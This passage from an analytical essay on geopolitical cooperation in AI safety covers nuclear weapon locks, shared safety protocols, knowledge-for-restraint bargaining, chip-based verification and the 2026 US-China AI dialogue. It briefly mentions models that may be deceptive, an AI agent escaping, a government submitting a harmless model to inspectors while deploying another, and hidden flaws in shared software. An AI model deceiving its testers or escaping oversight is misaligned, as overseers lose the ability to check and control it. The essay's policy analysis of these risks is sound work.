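| China, 1990s | Some exchanges between laboratories, but not advanced locks | Accusations of Chinese spying ended the exchanges in 1999 |
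| Pakistan, after 2001 | Training and equipment for guarding weapons, but not advanced locks | American secrecy, and Pakistani fear of hidden controls |

The Soviet case best supports Ding's argument. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's chief lawyer described the purpose of the locks in a public speech. Relations between the two countries were very poor, but the idea was simple enough to pass on without cooperation.

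In Russia, American engineers had to help install and adapt equipment at secret sites. Some of the scientists had met during the 1988 measurements at the test sites, so cooperation on a small technical project did spill over into a larger one. But this happened after the Cold War, when Russia needed money and no longer treated the United States as its main enemy. Russia ended most of this work in 2014, after relations broke down over its annexation of Crimea.

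Four cases can't separate the effect of scientific contact from that of friendly politics, because scientists usually meet more often when their governments get along. China and Pakistan could also have lacked locks for reasons unrelated to tacit knowledge. Pakistani officials worried that an American lock might contain a secret way to disable their weapons. A Chinese or American ministry would have the same worry about using the other country's tool to monitor its AI.

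Much AI safety research, like the speech about locks, can be shared publicly. A company can describe a training method in a paper, and engineers anywhere can try it. But making it work on a different model may take months of adjustment that the paper doesn't describe. If Ding is right, rivals will share ideas and tests more easily than complete safety systems.

### What AI rivals could share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) considers several ways in which joint research could backfire. The research could advance dangerous capabilities, help a rival more than one's own side, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a flaw in shared software. Bucknall and colleagues find that research on verification and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation.

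Shared protocols cover things like what a developer checks before releasing a model and whom it tells after an accident. Rivals learn little from them about how to build better AI. Verification research is about how to check that a party keeps an agreement, and both sides must understand the methods to trust the results.

Tests of dangerous capabilities are harder to share. A developer can use tasks that measure how well an agent breaks into networks to train its own agents, and the answers may reveal weaknesses in real systems. Two governments could instead share the general design of a test while keeping their own tasks secret, which would let them compare methods but not scores.

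The main objection is that safety work can unintentionally spread capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began largely as safety research and later helped turn language models into popular products.

One reply is that a rival can already read most of this work, so cooperation does harm only through what the rival learns beyond the published papers. The helper may gain more than this from the rival's greater safety. For example, if sharing a method cuts the chance of a disaster in the rival's programme by 2 percentage points, and the helper would lose 100 units in such a disaster, the helper gains 2 units on average. If the method also raises the rival's chance of winning the race by 1 point, and the helper would lose 50 units if the rival won, the expected loss is 0.5 units. With these probabilities, sharing is worthwhile unless the helper thinks a defeat would be more than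 twice as bad as the disaster.

This reply works for methods that improve safety a lot and capability only a little. It is weak when rivals are hostile and fear defeat more than an accident, and it depends on the rival using the method to reduce risk rather than to take more risks.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader might also trade its knowledge for a rival's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a race to build AI powerful enough to transform society, in which some discoveries turn out to harm everyone. The leader can offer to share part of its research if the laggard gives up one kind of technology.

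The idea comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, under which countries that promise not to acquire nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear energy, partly through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. Stafford and Trager think civilian help contributed to this, along with the protection nuclear powers offer their allies. They also acknowledge the worry that the help has spread weapons technology, which is another form of the leak objection.

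In the model, the leader often cannot use money to persuade the laggard to stop racing. If the leader pays a lump sum, the laggard can take it and keep racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop paying once it is too far ahead for the laggard to catch up. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. Sharing knowledge avoids the problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise.

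Whether the two sides can make such a deal depends on how far one is ahead of the other. When small advances in AI bring little benefit, a leader can persuade a laggard to stay out if the laggard is far enough behind. When small advances are worth more and the prize for finishing first is large, the laggard has to be close enough to force the leader to bargain. Under some conditions, the gap must be neither too small nor too large.

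Stafford and Trager show in two extensions of the model that neither side needs perfect knowledge of what the other is doing. They add that a leader would often find it hard to profit from a discovery while hiding it, because the leader would have to sell products based on the discovery. This argument is weaker for intelligence agencies, because they don't sell products.

Their model covers research in general and leaves out spending on safety. Safety knowledge might be a poor reward for restraint. A leader that fears a disaster in the laggard's programme will want the laggard to have the best safety methods even if it shows no restraint, so the threat to withhold them is not believable. Access to advanced chips or useful AI models would be a stronger reward, but the laggard could also use those to race.

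### What verification would need

Even an agreement that suits both sides needs a way to catch cheating. Fujimoto and Benz, of the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, argue that AI researchers must take a leading role in arms control because diplomats and weapons inspectors aren't ready for AI.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Because the two missiles carried different warheads, inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons, without opening the missiles or learning how the warheads worked.

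AI has no such measurement yet, and Fujimoto and Benz mention other differences from nuclear weapons. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, but companies lead the development of AI. Nuclear weapons are physical objects that need large facilities, whereas software is easy to copy. AI also advances so quickly that a treaty could be out of date before negotiators finish it. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for arms control, and point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness without setting limits.

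Present safety research leaves large gaps for an inspector:

| What an inspector must establish | What safety research offers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| How much computing power a rival has | Very little | Reliable records of chips from the factory to the data centre |
| What the rival did with it | Methods for documenting a company's own training runs | Evidence that a dishonest developer cannot fake |
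| Which model its armed forces use | Tests of whatever model the developer provides | A way to match the tested model to the one on a classified network |
| Whether that model stays within a limit | Behavioural tests and early interpretability tools | Results that both sides trust, without revealing the model's weights |

The gaps all arise because most safety tests assume that the developer wants to know the truth about its model, even if the model itself may be deceptive. An inspector has to assume that the developer may cheat too. For example, a government could submit a harmless model for testing and use a different one in its command posts.

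Yonadav Shavit proposed a partial solution in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). AI chips would regularly save records of the model they were training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and developers would have to show that the records matched the training they had declared. If 1% of the chips held evidence of a forbidden training run, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one of those chips.

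The calculation works only for chips that inspectors know about. They can't sample chips in a secret data centre, so Shavit also wants authorities to track who owns advanced chips. His method is meant for large training runs, so a military could still retrain a permitted model on a few chips for a forbidden purpose.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) propose using several methods at once, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers, so that anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat all of them. They acknowledge that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of these technologies.

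AI researchers are well placed to develop better measurements, which can settle whether a model or a data centre exceeds an agreed limit. But the test bans suggest that better measurements can't make a government accept inspectors in a classified facility.

### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China have started to talk about AI risks. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September 2026 that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit that week, the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House also promised a meeting by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super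 intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

It is unclear whether the November round took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri wrote in the Chinese news outlet Caixin that it was still due that month.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting contains this agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that AI should stay under human control and did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's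 *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described covers more kinds of operation, but nobody has said how much human involvement is enough or how either side could check it.

The planned AI incident channel between the US and China would give Washington a quick way to explain that it had not ordered an attack if an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that both would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Safety research could help companies detect an AI agent's escape, which they must do before they can report it. Yuyuan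 Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, wants the two countries to define serious loss of control, set deadlines for reports and decide what happens if one of them fails to report.

The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This resembles the shared protocols that Bucknall and colleagues consider suitable for cooperation, and the technical cooperation that Mitrany advocated. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, both economic officials, led the September session, which addressed risk in general rather than any particular weapon.

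So far the cooperation has not extended to the main dispute, which is over chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported. Because the AI dialogue is held within trade talks, China could more easily offer progress on AI incidents in return for looser chip controls, but a quarrel over chips could also stop the AI talks.

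Critics fear that leaders will point to such talks when voters demand action, while they continue to race and build whatever they like. The 1963 test ban gives this objection some support. Once tests no longer spread fallout, public pressure for a complete ban faded, and underground testing continued for decades.

The best reply is that the treaty was still worth having, because it protected people from fallout and there is little reason to think a complete ban would have followed soon without it. An incident channel could similarly prevent an accident from becoming a war, even if both countries develop AI as fast as before. The objection is stronger when talks replace a limit that governments would otherwise have accepted, but that does not seem to be the case now. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom The Straits Times quoted before the Shenzhen meeting, considered an arms control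 treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".
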